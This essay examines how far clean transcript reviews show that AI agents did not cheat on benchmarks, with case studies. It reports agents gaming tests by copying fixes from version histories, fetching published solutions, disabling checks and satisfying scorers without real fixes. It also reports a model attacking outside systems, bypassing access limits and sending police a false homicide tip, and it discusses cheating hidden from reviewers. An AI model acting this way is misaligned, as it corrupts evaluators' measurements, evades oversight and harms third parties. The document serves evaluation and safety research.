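# What reading agent transcripts can and cannot establish about the absence of cheating

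## What a transcript is and what a clean review claims

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, without a person directing each step. Companies and government institutes measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check of whether each attempt passed. Sometimes an agent passes by cheating, for example by finding the answer somewhere it should not have looked or by tampering with the check. The scores don't distinguish these passes from legitimate ones, so evaluators also read transcripts, the stored records of what agents wrote and did. Often they find cheating. When they find none, they report a clean review, and readers tend to assume the scores were earned honestly. Whether that assumption is justified depends on what a transcript contains, what the reviewers counted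 as cheating, and how likely they were to notice it.

### One attempt, from instruction to score

Suppose an agent's benchmark task is to repair a calendar library that wrongly gives February 1900 twenty-nine days. The transcript opens with instructions: a general message about the agent's role and tools, then the bug report, perhaps with a rule against looking at later versions of the library. The model then writes some reasoning (also called chain of thought), which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Here it writes that the code probably ignores the exception for century years. It then makes a tool call, a request to print the file that holds the leap-year function. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and stores the transcript. It carries out the request and returns the file's contents as tool output. The model edits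 one line, runs the library's own tests, sees them pass and submits. A scorer, the program or model that decides whether an attempt passed, then runs a separate set of tests and records a pass.

Real transcripts are much longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had nine models attempt 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that most of the 6,390 resulting transcripts contain 100 to 800 messages, and many exceed 10,000 words.

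Transcripts also vary in what they contain. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every log has the inputs and the model's responses, but reasoning is available only for some models and set-ups, and only some logs include events such as file operations and network requests. Even when a harness records reasoning, there may be little of it. In the AISI study, one developer's reasoning models barely used reasoning, although the testers had set it to "high", and another model left its visible commentary blank in more than three quarters of its messages. A reviewer of such an attempt sees commands and results and has to infer their purpose.

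In the calendar example, the transcript shows the command that ran the tests and what it printed. If the command also changed a file or contacted a server without printing anything, the transcript may show no sign of it. The transcript may also omit the scorer's tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing the scorer's input, criteria and decision alongside the submission. It adds that nobody can classify an attempt as cheating without the full instructions, which in practice are split among the benchmark, the agent software and the model's provider. In the calendar example, those instructions determine whether opening a later version of the library is ordinary diligence or cheating.

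The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, had the same problem with AI reviewers, language models instructed to read transcripts and flag cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers struggled to tell from a transcript alone whether the attempt had passed. They also flagged legitimate solutions as unintended ones, and became much more reliable once CAISI supplied the intended solution. So a competent review needs more than the transcript, and a reader of a clean result has reason to ask what else the reviewers were given.

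### What counts as cheating

Cheating means getting credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend and would not accept. Researchers also call it reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two kinds in their 2025 write-up of CAISI's evaluation logs.

In solution contamination, the agent gets information that improperly reveals the solution. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the agent must recover a secret string, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had located a published walkthrough online and submitted the string it contained. In grader gaming, the agent produces something that scores well without doing the job. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real past bugs in open-source software, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it disabled the check instead.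 The calendar task allows both kinds of cheating. An agent could copy the repair from a newer release, or it could write a function that returns the right answer for 1900 and leaves all other century years broken.

Evaluators disagree about whether an agent must know it is cheating for its behavior to count as cheating. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* argues that, for measurement, only the evaluator's intent matters, because an unintended solution spoils the score whatever the model understood. CAISI therefore counted looking up answers on Cybench as cheating, even though its instructions had never told models not to do so. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls a pass a violation only if the transcript shows a concrete way around the evaluation, shows that the agent knowingly chose it (unless the act is deceptive in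 itself), and shows that it affected the grade or was meant to. A pass that doesn't meet these criteria can still count as "unearned". So even when a review reports no violations in this sense, some agents may have passed using answers they should not have had. This is presumably more likely if the harness did not save the reasoning that reviewers would use to judge what the agent knew.

Reviewers have to distinguish cheating from three other things that appear in transcripts. The simplest is honest failure. Agents refuse tasks, get stuck, or say that the problem has no solution; one model in the AISI study failed to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. These failures earn no credit, so they aren't cheating, but they do make a clean review less impressive. An agent that gives up at the first message has had little opportunity to cheat, so a thousand honest transcripts are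 weaker evidence if three hundred of them are refusals.

A pass caused by a weak test is harder to tell apart from cheating. Suppose the agent adds the rule that century years are not leap years, believes the job is done, and forgets that 2000 was a leap year. If the scorer's tests don't include 2000, the broken work passes. A review that looks only for cheating will rightly report nothing, but the score is still wrong. Luo and colleagues classify such cases as unearned rather than as violations, because the remedy is a better test. The boundary between the categories is not sharp. When two of them independently sorted 39 transcripts into legitimate, unearned and violation, they agreed on 31, and the same person was harsher in all eight disagreements. The sample is too small to prove much, but the pattern looks more like a difference in thresholds than carelessness.

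Attempts to cheat can also fail. CAISI saw agents edit the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which gained them nothing because the scorer restores the originals before grading. Every model it checked on Cybench tried at some point to guess the secret string, and no guess worked. Such failed attempts were far more common than successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, but that, to the best of the institute's knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results. These findings are compatible because the first is about attempts and the second is about successes that reviewers missed.

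### Four claims

A clean review is a review of transcripts that reports no cheating. People use one to support at least four different claims:

1. This attempt was honest.
2. Cheating in this set of attempts is rarer than some stated figure.
3. Nobody cheated in this set.
4. This model does not cheat.

Each claim takes more to establish than the one above it. To judge a single attempt, a reviewer needs one complete transcript, the rules and the intended solution. To say that fewer than one attempt in a hundred involved cheating, reviewers must read many transcripts and have some idea of how often they miss cheating, but the claim can still be true if they miss a few cases. "Nobody cheated in this set" is false if they overlook even one case among thousands of transcripts. "This model does not cheat" also covers attempts that nobody has run yet, on tasks that may offer opportunities to cheat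 that the reviewed ones did not.

Results from Luo and colleagues show how wide that last gap is. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, they confirmed violations on 71 of 104 tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had passed, and on none of 96 that the later GPT-6 Astra had passed. The zero covers only passing attempts at those 96 tasks, and they do not conclude from it that the newer model does not cheat. The rates depend on what each task leaves open to exploitation, and the researchers had not run the different models under the same conditions, including the same access to the network and to the projects' version histories.

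Published clean reviews seldom specify which claim they are making. Poolside, the AI company behind the *Laguna* models, knew that agents could find leaked solutions to several benchmarks in the benchmarks' files or on the web. It removed the leaked solutions from the files, built an AI reviewer to detect these strategies, and added some manual review. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) then states that Poolside "did not find significant reward hacking in the runs". The word "significant" implies that cheating was rarer than some figure, but the statement doesn't give the figure. The AI reviewer also covers only the strategies it was built to detect, so any assurance about other kinds of cheating has to come from the manual review, and the statement doesn't specify how extensive that was.

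AISI goes further. Its staff manually review transcripts for all of its published capability evaluations, and it states in effect that no model successfully cheated in the set, "to the best of our knowledge". That qualification matters because the claim covers only cheating that the reviewers would have noticed.

### When finding nothing is evidence

The principle behind all four claims is that finding no cheating is evidence that there was none only to the extent that the review would probably have found cheating if it had occurred.

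Medical statisticians have made this point for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it shows no significant difference between treatments. They describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. If the difference the investigators cared about was real, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a significant result. When it didn't produce one, the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. The same mistake made doctors slow to appreciate clot-dissolving drugs as a treatment after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials had shown a significant benefit, but the trials pooled together showed a 22% reduction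 in deaths.

Like the trial, which needed more patients, a transcript review can fail because reviewers read too few transcripts. It can also fail because the kind of cheating in question leaves no trace in any transcript, and then reading more of them won't help. The trial could not have failed in this second way, or at least not so easily.

Elliott Sober holds that the slogan in Altman and Bland's title is strictly false, and that it should be read charitably as saying that absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, describes Sober's position and proposes another reading, that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence, because objective evidence requires objective likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of an observation if a given hypothesis is true. For a transcript review, the likelihood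 that matters is the probability of finding nothing if agents did cheat.

An essay on Read the Sequences gives a short argument for Sober's side. A person's estimate before looking is a weighted average of the estimate they would hold after finding something and the one they would hold after finding nothing. If finding something would raise the estimate, finding nothing must lower it, though perhaps only slightly. The size of the drop depends on how reliably the thing they are looking for leaves signs. That seems right for clean reviews, but it leaves room for Strevens's worry, because an evaluator who has never measured how often the reviewers miss cheating can only guess how much a clean review should lower their estimate.

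*The epistemology of absence-based inference* uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's term "epistemic coverage". Roughly, a source covers a subject if, for most facts about it, someone relying on the source would have evidence of the fact if it were true and not otherwise. A review might cover web searches very well but barely cover another route to the answer, so a single verdict of "clean" can be strong evidence about one kind of cheating and almost none about another.

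Three rates make this measurable. The detection rate is the share of cheating transcripts that a review flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. If 100 transcripts contain cheating and the review flags 80, the detection rate is 80% and the miss rate is 20%. The miss rate corresponds to the 5% chance in the bleeding trial. AISI estimated its AI reviewer's miss rate by running it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. AISI still describes its counts as lower bounds, rightly, because known examples include only cheating that somebody noticed.

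The false alarm rate is the share of honest transcripts that a review wrongly flags. It matters even when a review flags nothing, because evaluators usually lower it by accepting a lower detection rate. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several AI reviewers each rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and the reported detections are those with an average rating of at least 5. Raising that cut-off would flag fewer honest transcripts but miss more that contain cheating. A reviewer that never flagged anything would have no false alarms, and its reviews would always be clean.

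The base rate is the share of attempts in the population under study that involve cheating, whether or not a review flags them. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced the successful solution in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and they call this figure a lower bound because people had confirmed the cases found but nobody could count the cases missed. A clean review of agents that cheat on half their tasks should leave more doubt than a clean review, by the same reviewers, of agents that rarely cheat. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the difference.

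## Three views of what a clean review shows

Evaluators who agree on Bayes' rule can still disagree about how much evidence a clean review provides, because they put different probabilities into the rule. Some think systematic reading is what makes a benchmark result credible. Others think a clean review is better evidence about the reviewers and their records than about the agent. Still others would rather put the effort into building tasks that agents cannot cheat on. These views overlap. AISI staff, for instance, co-wrote the two main papers in favor of reading transcripts, and AISI also publishes some of the strongest caveats about it.

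### Systematic reading makes results credible

Kirgis and colleagues make the fullest case that evaluators need transcripts. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. A score reduces an attempt of perhaps thousands of steps to pass or fail. The same pass could come from an agent that understood a bug or from one that copied the fix out of the project's history.
2. People rely on scores to conclude that an agent is capable, that it will be useful and that it is safe to deploy. All of these conclusions depend on how the agent reached its result.
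3. Better benchmarks won't remove the problem, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut that agents will find.
4. Transcripts, unlike scores, show how the agent reached its result.
5. So evaluators have to analyze transcripts before anyone can trust the scores.

Or, in their words, "Benchmarks tell us what the agent achieved; only logs reveal how and why."

This is an argument that reading is necessary. They add, "We do not claim log analysis is sufficient for trustworthy evaluation". Someone could therefore accept all five steps and still hold that a review that finds nothing shows very little.

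Their own demonstration has the same limit. They studied τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated airline customers, and looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They then asked language models whether the failed answers deserved a pass, and checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, for example because the answer key contradicted the airline's own policy. Without those tasks, the average rate at which agents passed a task on all five tries rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. No one could have learned this from the scores. But the researchers could confirm the faults by hand only because they had found them, and a review that finds no problems can't be confirmed in this way.

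Kirgis and colleagues also address the objection that large-scale reading has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it is supposed to check, since it relies on AI reviewers with complicated instructions, and someone has to evaluate those reviewers, and so on. They reply that looking for one specified behavior in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still review transcripts competently. That seems right for blatant acts, such as editing a test file. It is less convincing for cheating that looks like ordinary work, and they don't measure the difference between the two cases.

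Dubois and colleagues describe a seven-step method for reading transcripts, which is to define the purpose, assemble the transcripts, explore them, sharpen the question, build an automated detector, validate it against human labels and use the results. They warn that exploration alone "is not sufficient to establish rigorous evidence". For clean reviews, validation matters most. They say that if a detector reports only its hits, people must also read a sample of the transcripts it did not flag to find out what it missed. Four people signed both papers, so the two are closer to one position than to independent support for it.

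Their worked example concerns refusals on cybersecurity tasks. A search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" found some refusals but missed others that agents had phrased differently. A language model given four defined categories did much better, labeling 99.0% of the validation cases correctly. But when the researchers reviewed the validation results, they noticed agents abandoning tasks by declaring them unsolvable, and had to widen their definition to include this. So even a detector that agreed almost perfectly with its human labels depended on someone noticing what the definition had left out. Refusals are also relatively easy to detect. Dubois and colleagues call them relatively objective, and say that AI reviewers do better on explicit signs of cheating than on subtle ones. They list two open questions: how large a validation set should be, and how fast reliability falls as transcripts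 get longer.

Government evaluators in both Britain and the United States back the method. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the practices it contributed to the guide, and UK AISI had already tried an early version in its 2025 case study of 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts. The study used three methods:

- Manual review. Staff read a selection of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything that suggested a fault.
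- Holistic description. They measured how long the transcripts were, what kinds of messages they contained and which tools the agents called.
- Targeted checks. They ran keyword searches, and asked a language model about individual messages, for instance whether a message declared the task impossible.

The reading turned up agents that refused, gave up or got stuck in loops, and the measurements showed the extent of these problems. In one cluster of transcripts, each about 800 messages long, 95% of one model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", typically sent through the tool for submitting answers. The model called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. On ten tasks that no model solved, three older models spent between 20% and 60% of their messages calling the task unsolvable, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. UK AISI concluded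 that it would have missed faults affecting its capability estimates if it had accepted the pass rates without further checks.

The study reports no cheating, but almost none of its checks could have found any. The staff read only failed attempts by hand, and these cannot contain cheating that earned credit. They used a language model to check messages from ten solved tasks for refusals, resignation and eccentric language, but its input included neither the tool calls nor the reasoning. A more relevant check found no transcript so short that the agent must have guessed the answer at once or encountered a broken scorer. The staff wanted a better protocol, with a sampling procedure that "statistically bounds the prevalence of a feature". A reader who knew only that experts had analyzed 6,390 transcripts and reported no cheating would badly overestimate the strength of this evidence.

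### A clean review describes the reviewer

Reviewers can report only what they recognize in the record. Records can be incomplete, an agent's written reasoning can leave out the decisive step, and readers easily miss rare events. A clean review therefore depends on the records and the reviewers as well as on the agent, and without separate information about the first two, nobody can tell how much the result reflects the agent's behavior.

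The evidence for this view comes mostly from evaluators' caveats about their own findings. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully, and it defines success in parentheses as "i.e. not been caught". It could therefore know of a successful case only if it discovered one afterwards. AISI also concludes that neither a model's account of its actions nor its written reasoning reliably reveals cheating, and expects that its current methods may work less well on more capable models. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report based on interviews with experts, examines how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

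Some researchers use a separate verdict for cases where evidence is missing. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a set of tests, sees one fail and reports that all of them passed. If the agent's reasoning just before the report notes the failure, it supports a finding of dishonesty. If the reasoning isn't available, the report is still false, but the verdict on honesty is "inconclusive". The same verdict would be useful in reviews for cheating, because it separates attempts that reviewers found honest from attempts they couldn't judge.

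Luo and colleagues, by contrast, treat every pass in their audit as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence against it. This protects agents from false accusations, but a count of zero violations can then include passes with too little evidence either way. They partly compensate for this with a second AI judge, which tries to establish a violation in every pass the first judge cleared, without seeing the first judge's verdict.

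METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, takes the skeptical view furthest in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehavior. METR found this reassuring in one respect: if OpenAI caught and reported these fairly overt problems, it would probably catch worse ones too. Then METR turned the point around: "If future models display much fewer undesirable propensities, we could become more concerned". Its worry is that models may by then have learned to evade detection. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

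METR's position is consistent, even if it may look as if METR would worry whatever it found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is honest, a 40% chance that it cheats openly and a 10% chance that it cheats in ways no reviewer would catch. If a review that always catches open cheating finds none, the evaluator should raise the probability of honesty from 50% to 83% (50/60) and that of hidden cheating from 10% to 17% (10/60). METR is concerned with misbehavior far more serious than cheating on tests, and in such cases even a modest rise in the chance of concealment could outweigh the greater chance of honesty.

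METR's results also show how much a model's estimated time horizon can depend on detecting cheating. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR counted the detected cheating as failure, it estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. When it counted the same attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Reviewers who had missed every case would have reported that higher estimate and no cheating. When METR discarded the attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

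CAISI shares the worry about rare events and warns that spot-checking "may not be enough to catch infrequent behavior like cheating", so it uses AI reviewers to read far more transcripts than people could. During development, it deliberately made these reviewers overzealous. They flagged, for example, any web search or any successful solution that differed from the expected one, and people then sorted out the false alarms.

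The skeptics have established that a clean review should come with an estimate of its detection rate, and that the estimate has to cover cheating the agent tried to hide. Taken too far, though, their argument would count against every measurement, since every instrument can miss things.

### Reading comes too late

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game*, object that transcript review "can only be applied after the hack happens". If no agent has yet used a benchmark's loophole, no transcript will contain any sign of it, and the next model may find it. They add that earlier experiments have shown automated detectors to be "gullible and unreliable", and that evaluators have to pay for monitoring again on every run. Evaluators can, however, inspect the benchmark itself before any agent runs on it. The paper concludes that benchmarks "must be secure by design",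 and that designers should attack their own benchmarks before releasing them.

Wang and colleagues built a tool for this, BenchJack, in which an AI coding agent searches a benchmark for eight known kinds of flaw and tries to score points without doing any of the tasks. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. On some of these, BenchJack found another exploit after a patch stopped the original one. They describe the underlying flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". On benchmarks like these, a clean review is a weak guarantee even if correct, because it covers only the agents that have run so far.

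Wang and colleagues cite a growing body of work suggesting that monitoring is "insufficient in isolation", but they don't go as far as saying that confidence can come only from tasks that are impossible to cheat on. That stronger claim is hard to support, because a search for loopholes that finds none is also a negative finding with a miss rate. When Luo and colleagues repaired a task on SWE-bench Pro, they blocked the route an agent had used and confirmed that the old exploit failed. In a new run, one of seven attempts reached the protected material by another route. They closed that route too and saw no further access, but they describe such a result as "an empirical claim relative to that evaluation budget rather than a proof of unreachability". They add that scanning a benchmark shows what it permits, whereas auditing transcripts shows which loopholes models used and so which scores are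 wrong. A published score can be sound even if the benchmark had a loophole, as long as no agent used it.

Sealing a task also doesn't show what the agent would have done if the answers had been within reach. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, in an environment with no network access and no trace of the later fixes. The answers could not leak, but Gui found from the transcripts that nearly every model looked for them, mostly on the hardest tasks. The sealed environment is enough to establish that the agents did not find a leaked answer, but without the transcripts it would mislead someone who wants to claim that a model does not cheat. Sealing also cannot stop a model from remembering a fix from its training data. Gui counts this as honest work, though other evaluators might not want to give credit for it.

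### What all of them accept

All sides treat a confirmed case of cheating as strong evidence. A single case refutes the claim that nobody cheated, which even a thousand honest transcripts would not prove. Kirgis and colleagues note that evaluators looking for rare, serious incidents may need only a few, and that people can easily check each one by hand, but that it is hard to avoid missing any. AISI can call its counts lower bounds only because it takes the detected cases to be real. Wang and colleagues, who are the most critical of monitoring, derived their eight kinds of flaw from cheating that other people had already caught.

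Nobody defends relying on scores alone, and the remedies can be combined. CAISI reads transcripts to find loopholes and then closes them. It now runs coding evaluations fully offline, and on cybersecurity tasks it lets agents install software but visit only approved sites. It also rewrote vague rules in its instructions to agents, which reduced false alarms from its AI reviewers.

### Where they disagree

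The remaining disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Is the act in the record? Kirgis and colleagues require a harness that leaves out no significant part of the attempt. Where cheating leaves no trace, even a perfect reader will report a clean result.
2. Does written reasoning reveal it? Kirgis and colleagues say that intent often surfaces in the reasoning before any action shows it. AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing.
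3. Would a reviewer notice? The answer multiplies with how complete the record is. If the record contains 90% of cheating acts and reviewers notice 80% of those, the detection rate is 72%, and better reviewers alone can never raise it above 90%.
4. How common is cheating in the attempts under review? AISI saw every model try, but attempts that earn credit may be much rarer, and the rarer they are, the less a handful of clean transcripts adds to what the evaluator already believed.
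5. Can other checks replace reading? Wang and colleagues want designers to find the loopholes first. Luo and colleagues accept a repaired task only after new agents have attempted it and judges have read the transcripts of any passes.

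## Cases in which cheating was found only later

Past cases give some evidence of whether a reviewer would notice cheating. Evaluators have gone back to agents' transcripts several times and found cheating that nobody reported when the agents ran. Four cases between September 2025 and October 2026 are well documented. Sometimes the cheating was missed because nobody had searched the transcripts, and sometimes because people had read them to answer a different question. In one case the harness included the answers, so the agent's own conduct looked fairly ordinary.

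### Reviewers who were looking for something else

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets a copy of a software project from before its developers fixed a bug, along with its version history, the log of every change made to the code. That history should exclude changes made after that point, and the benchmark's maintainers believed their code removed them. In September 2025, issue 465 on the benchmark's public tracker showed that later changes remained, sometimes including the fix itself, and that agents had found them. According to NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, users of the benchmark discovered the problem.

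The evidence had been in the transcripts all along. In one, an agent working on pytest, a testing tool for Python, concluded that a later version had already fixed the bug and that it should apply the same fix. The maintainers had read and analyzed a large number of transcripts, but said afterwards that they hadn't been aware of this loophole. One of them added that only recent models seemed to use it, perhaps because they had learned during training to exploit loopholes. If that is right, much of the earlier reading was accurate at the time and went out of date as new models arrived. A reader could also easily miss the behavior, because developers consult version histories all the time and doing so looks like good practice unless the reader checks whether the changes are later than the bug.

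One maintainer said the problem had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs. Someone else in the discussion objected that the team had called its own search quick and preliminary and said it had no automatic way to check existing transcripts. The reassurance was therefore a rather weak negative finding, and it didn't hold for every later model. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Researchers then found that the model had taken the answer from the version history in 24.4% of its transcripts, and the corrected score was 76.2%. The score fell by much less than 24.4 points, presumably because the model failed some of those tasks anyway and could solve others unaided. The maintainers have since repaired the benchmark's environments, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has rerun two related benchmarks with the original history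 removed.

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show that a search can be accurate about the transcripts it covers and still miss incidents in others. That summer the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought its model Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside organizations' systems during exercises that should have been offline. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set with internet access that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In September the company reported that the review had found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar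 or worse severity".

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that a site had put behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

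The best-documented of these actions was a false homicide tip submitted through a police department's form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone in the area who matched the description. The page contained no description. Philadelphia police said that the tip was dated July 18, went to spam and never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

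Sending a false tip isn't cheating in the sense used here, since it doesn't seem to have earned Claude any credit illegitimately. Getting past a fee to reach data comes closer, if the data helped Claude finish a task. The case is still relevant because a record of the tip presumably existed from July 18, since Anthropic could quote it word for word. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but not filling in forms. A reviewer who checked transcripts only against those rules could have passed this one. Someone searching for incidents as serious as the break-ins could also have found it and correctly left it out. The September statement is still true, as far as anyone knows, but a reader who took it to mean that Claude had otherwise behaved well online would have been wrong.

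Anthropic's reviewers also found incidents in transcripts but misjudged them at first. In July the company said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief. It said it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

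The October report came out of a wider effort that followed the break-ins. Anthropic set up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behavior. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also built tests that imitate its own and other companies' incidents, including the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face. It has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

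### Transcripts that nobody had searched

CAISI's case is simpler. The transcripts were old ones that it had collected for other purposes. Meanwhile, other evaluators had begun to find models cheating. Scale AI, for example, caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and NIST notes that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. CAISI built an AI reviewer, ran it over the old transcripts, and had people validate each successful case that it went on to report. NIST published these results in December 2025:

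| Benchmark | Tasks | How the agent got credit | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found a published solution online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench | 15 | Produced the required effect without the intended vulnerability | Several tasks, by models including Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o |

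CVE-Bench asks an agent to attack a server through one known vulnerability. The scorer checks only the result, such as whether the server stops responding, and agents found other ways to cause it. Several models did so on the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks were more at fault than any one model. The benchmark's developers have since closed several loopholes. CAISI also realized that agents had found a Cybench solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

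After users reported the SWE-bench discovery, CAISI searched its transcripts for agents that had viewed later changes in the version history, which it might not have thought to do otherwise. It found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had sometimes viewed such changes, though never the actual fix for the bug it was working on.

These cases were fairly easy to recognize once someone looked. When GPT-5 looked up a Cybench solution, for example, the transcript showed both the command it used and the answer that came back. The cases seem to have been found late because nobody had checked the transcripts for cheating.

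CAISI warns that its reviewer may still have missed cases, and describes the figures as detections by its current tool, "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". The same caution applies to counts of zero. CAISI found no test-beating solutions from GPT-5, o3, Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified, but each model attempted each task only once. The models tested and the number of attempts also differed between benchmarks, because the transcripts came from evaluations that CAISI had designed for other reasons.

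Several groups have reviewed agent runs on Cybench. The benchmark's creators let agents use the network and reported seeing no leaked answers in the runs they examined. CAISI then found its four cases. In April 2026, *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, reported cheating in 16 of 464 successful transcripts (3.4%), across 13 of the 40 tasks and four models. The paper describes this as about four times more prevalent than previous work had estimated.

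The two audits covered different transcripts, so that comparison doesn't show that CAISI overlooked twelve cases. CAISI's transcripts came from its own controlled evaluations, whereas Stein and colleagues used a public collection of runs from the wider community. They found four times as many cases, but this is little evidence of relative prevalence. Their 3.4% is a share of successful attempts, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs, including failures. The models also differed. Two models in the new examples, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, came out after CAISI had published. As Stein and colleagues acknowledge, the creators' original clean result may also have been accurate for the runs they examined, but it couldn't support a claim about later models on the same benchmark.

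Anyone who had read these transcripts could have seen the cheating. On one cryptography puzzle, GPT-5.3-Codex worked on its own solution for about twenty turns, then wrote that it would check public write-ups, found one for the same puzzle, ran the published script and submitted the result. On another, GPT-5.4 spent more than thirty turns on its own attempts, considered whether to continue or fetch a known solution, and then fetched the official one.

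Counting such cases still took judgment. Stein and colleagues sort their 36 candidate transcripts into 16 in which the agent succeeded by using a published solution, 11 in which it tried to cheat but solved the puzzle legitimately, and 9 that the automated process had misclassified and people corrected. One passage in their appendix says that agents looked up solutions in 36 transcripts, which seems to include the nine they cleared. One agent worked out by itself how to break into the target, could not find the secret string in its environment, and submitted a published one. The scorer rejected it because the benchmark used a different string.

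### Answers that came with the harness

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on command-line tasks. Developers submit a model paired with a harness to its public leaderboard. At the end of March 2026, the top entry was ForgeCode, a harness running Claude Opus 4.6, with a pass rate of 81.8%. Stein and colleagues audited 1,264 successful transcripts from this entry and six other high-scoring ones. They confirmed nine cases in which ForgeCode's agent had received the answer, and found one failed attempt to cheat among the rest.

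ForgeCode automatically loaded a file of project guidelines into the model's instructions before the model began. The file was not part of the official tasks. One task asked which model had led a particular ranking in August 2025. In the four passing attempts, the agent first did research that didn't support the answer it eventually gave. It then opened the guidelines, found the expected answer, submitted it, and checked it against the same file.

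In the second task, the agent had to work out from 10,000 rows of data which variables influenced which others. In all five passing attempts, it wrote down the correct structure without analyzing the data. The agent revealed its source when it said it would use the known correct structure "from guidelines". The harness had put these guidelines in the model's instructions, but the transcripts left them out.

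The agent followed guidelines that its harness had supplied, as agents generally should, so it is hard to say whether the agent itself cheated. The entry still counts as cheating because it got credit in a way the benchmark's designers would not accept, but a reviewer who looked only for misconduct by the agent could reasonably have reported none.

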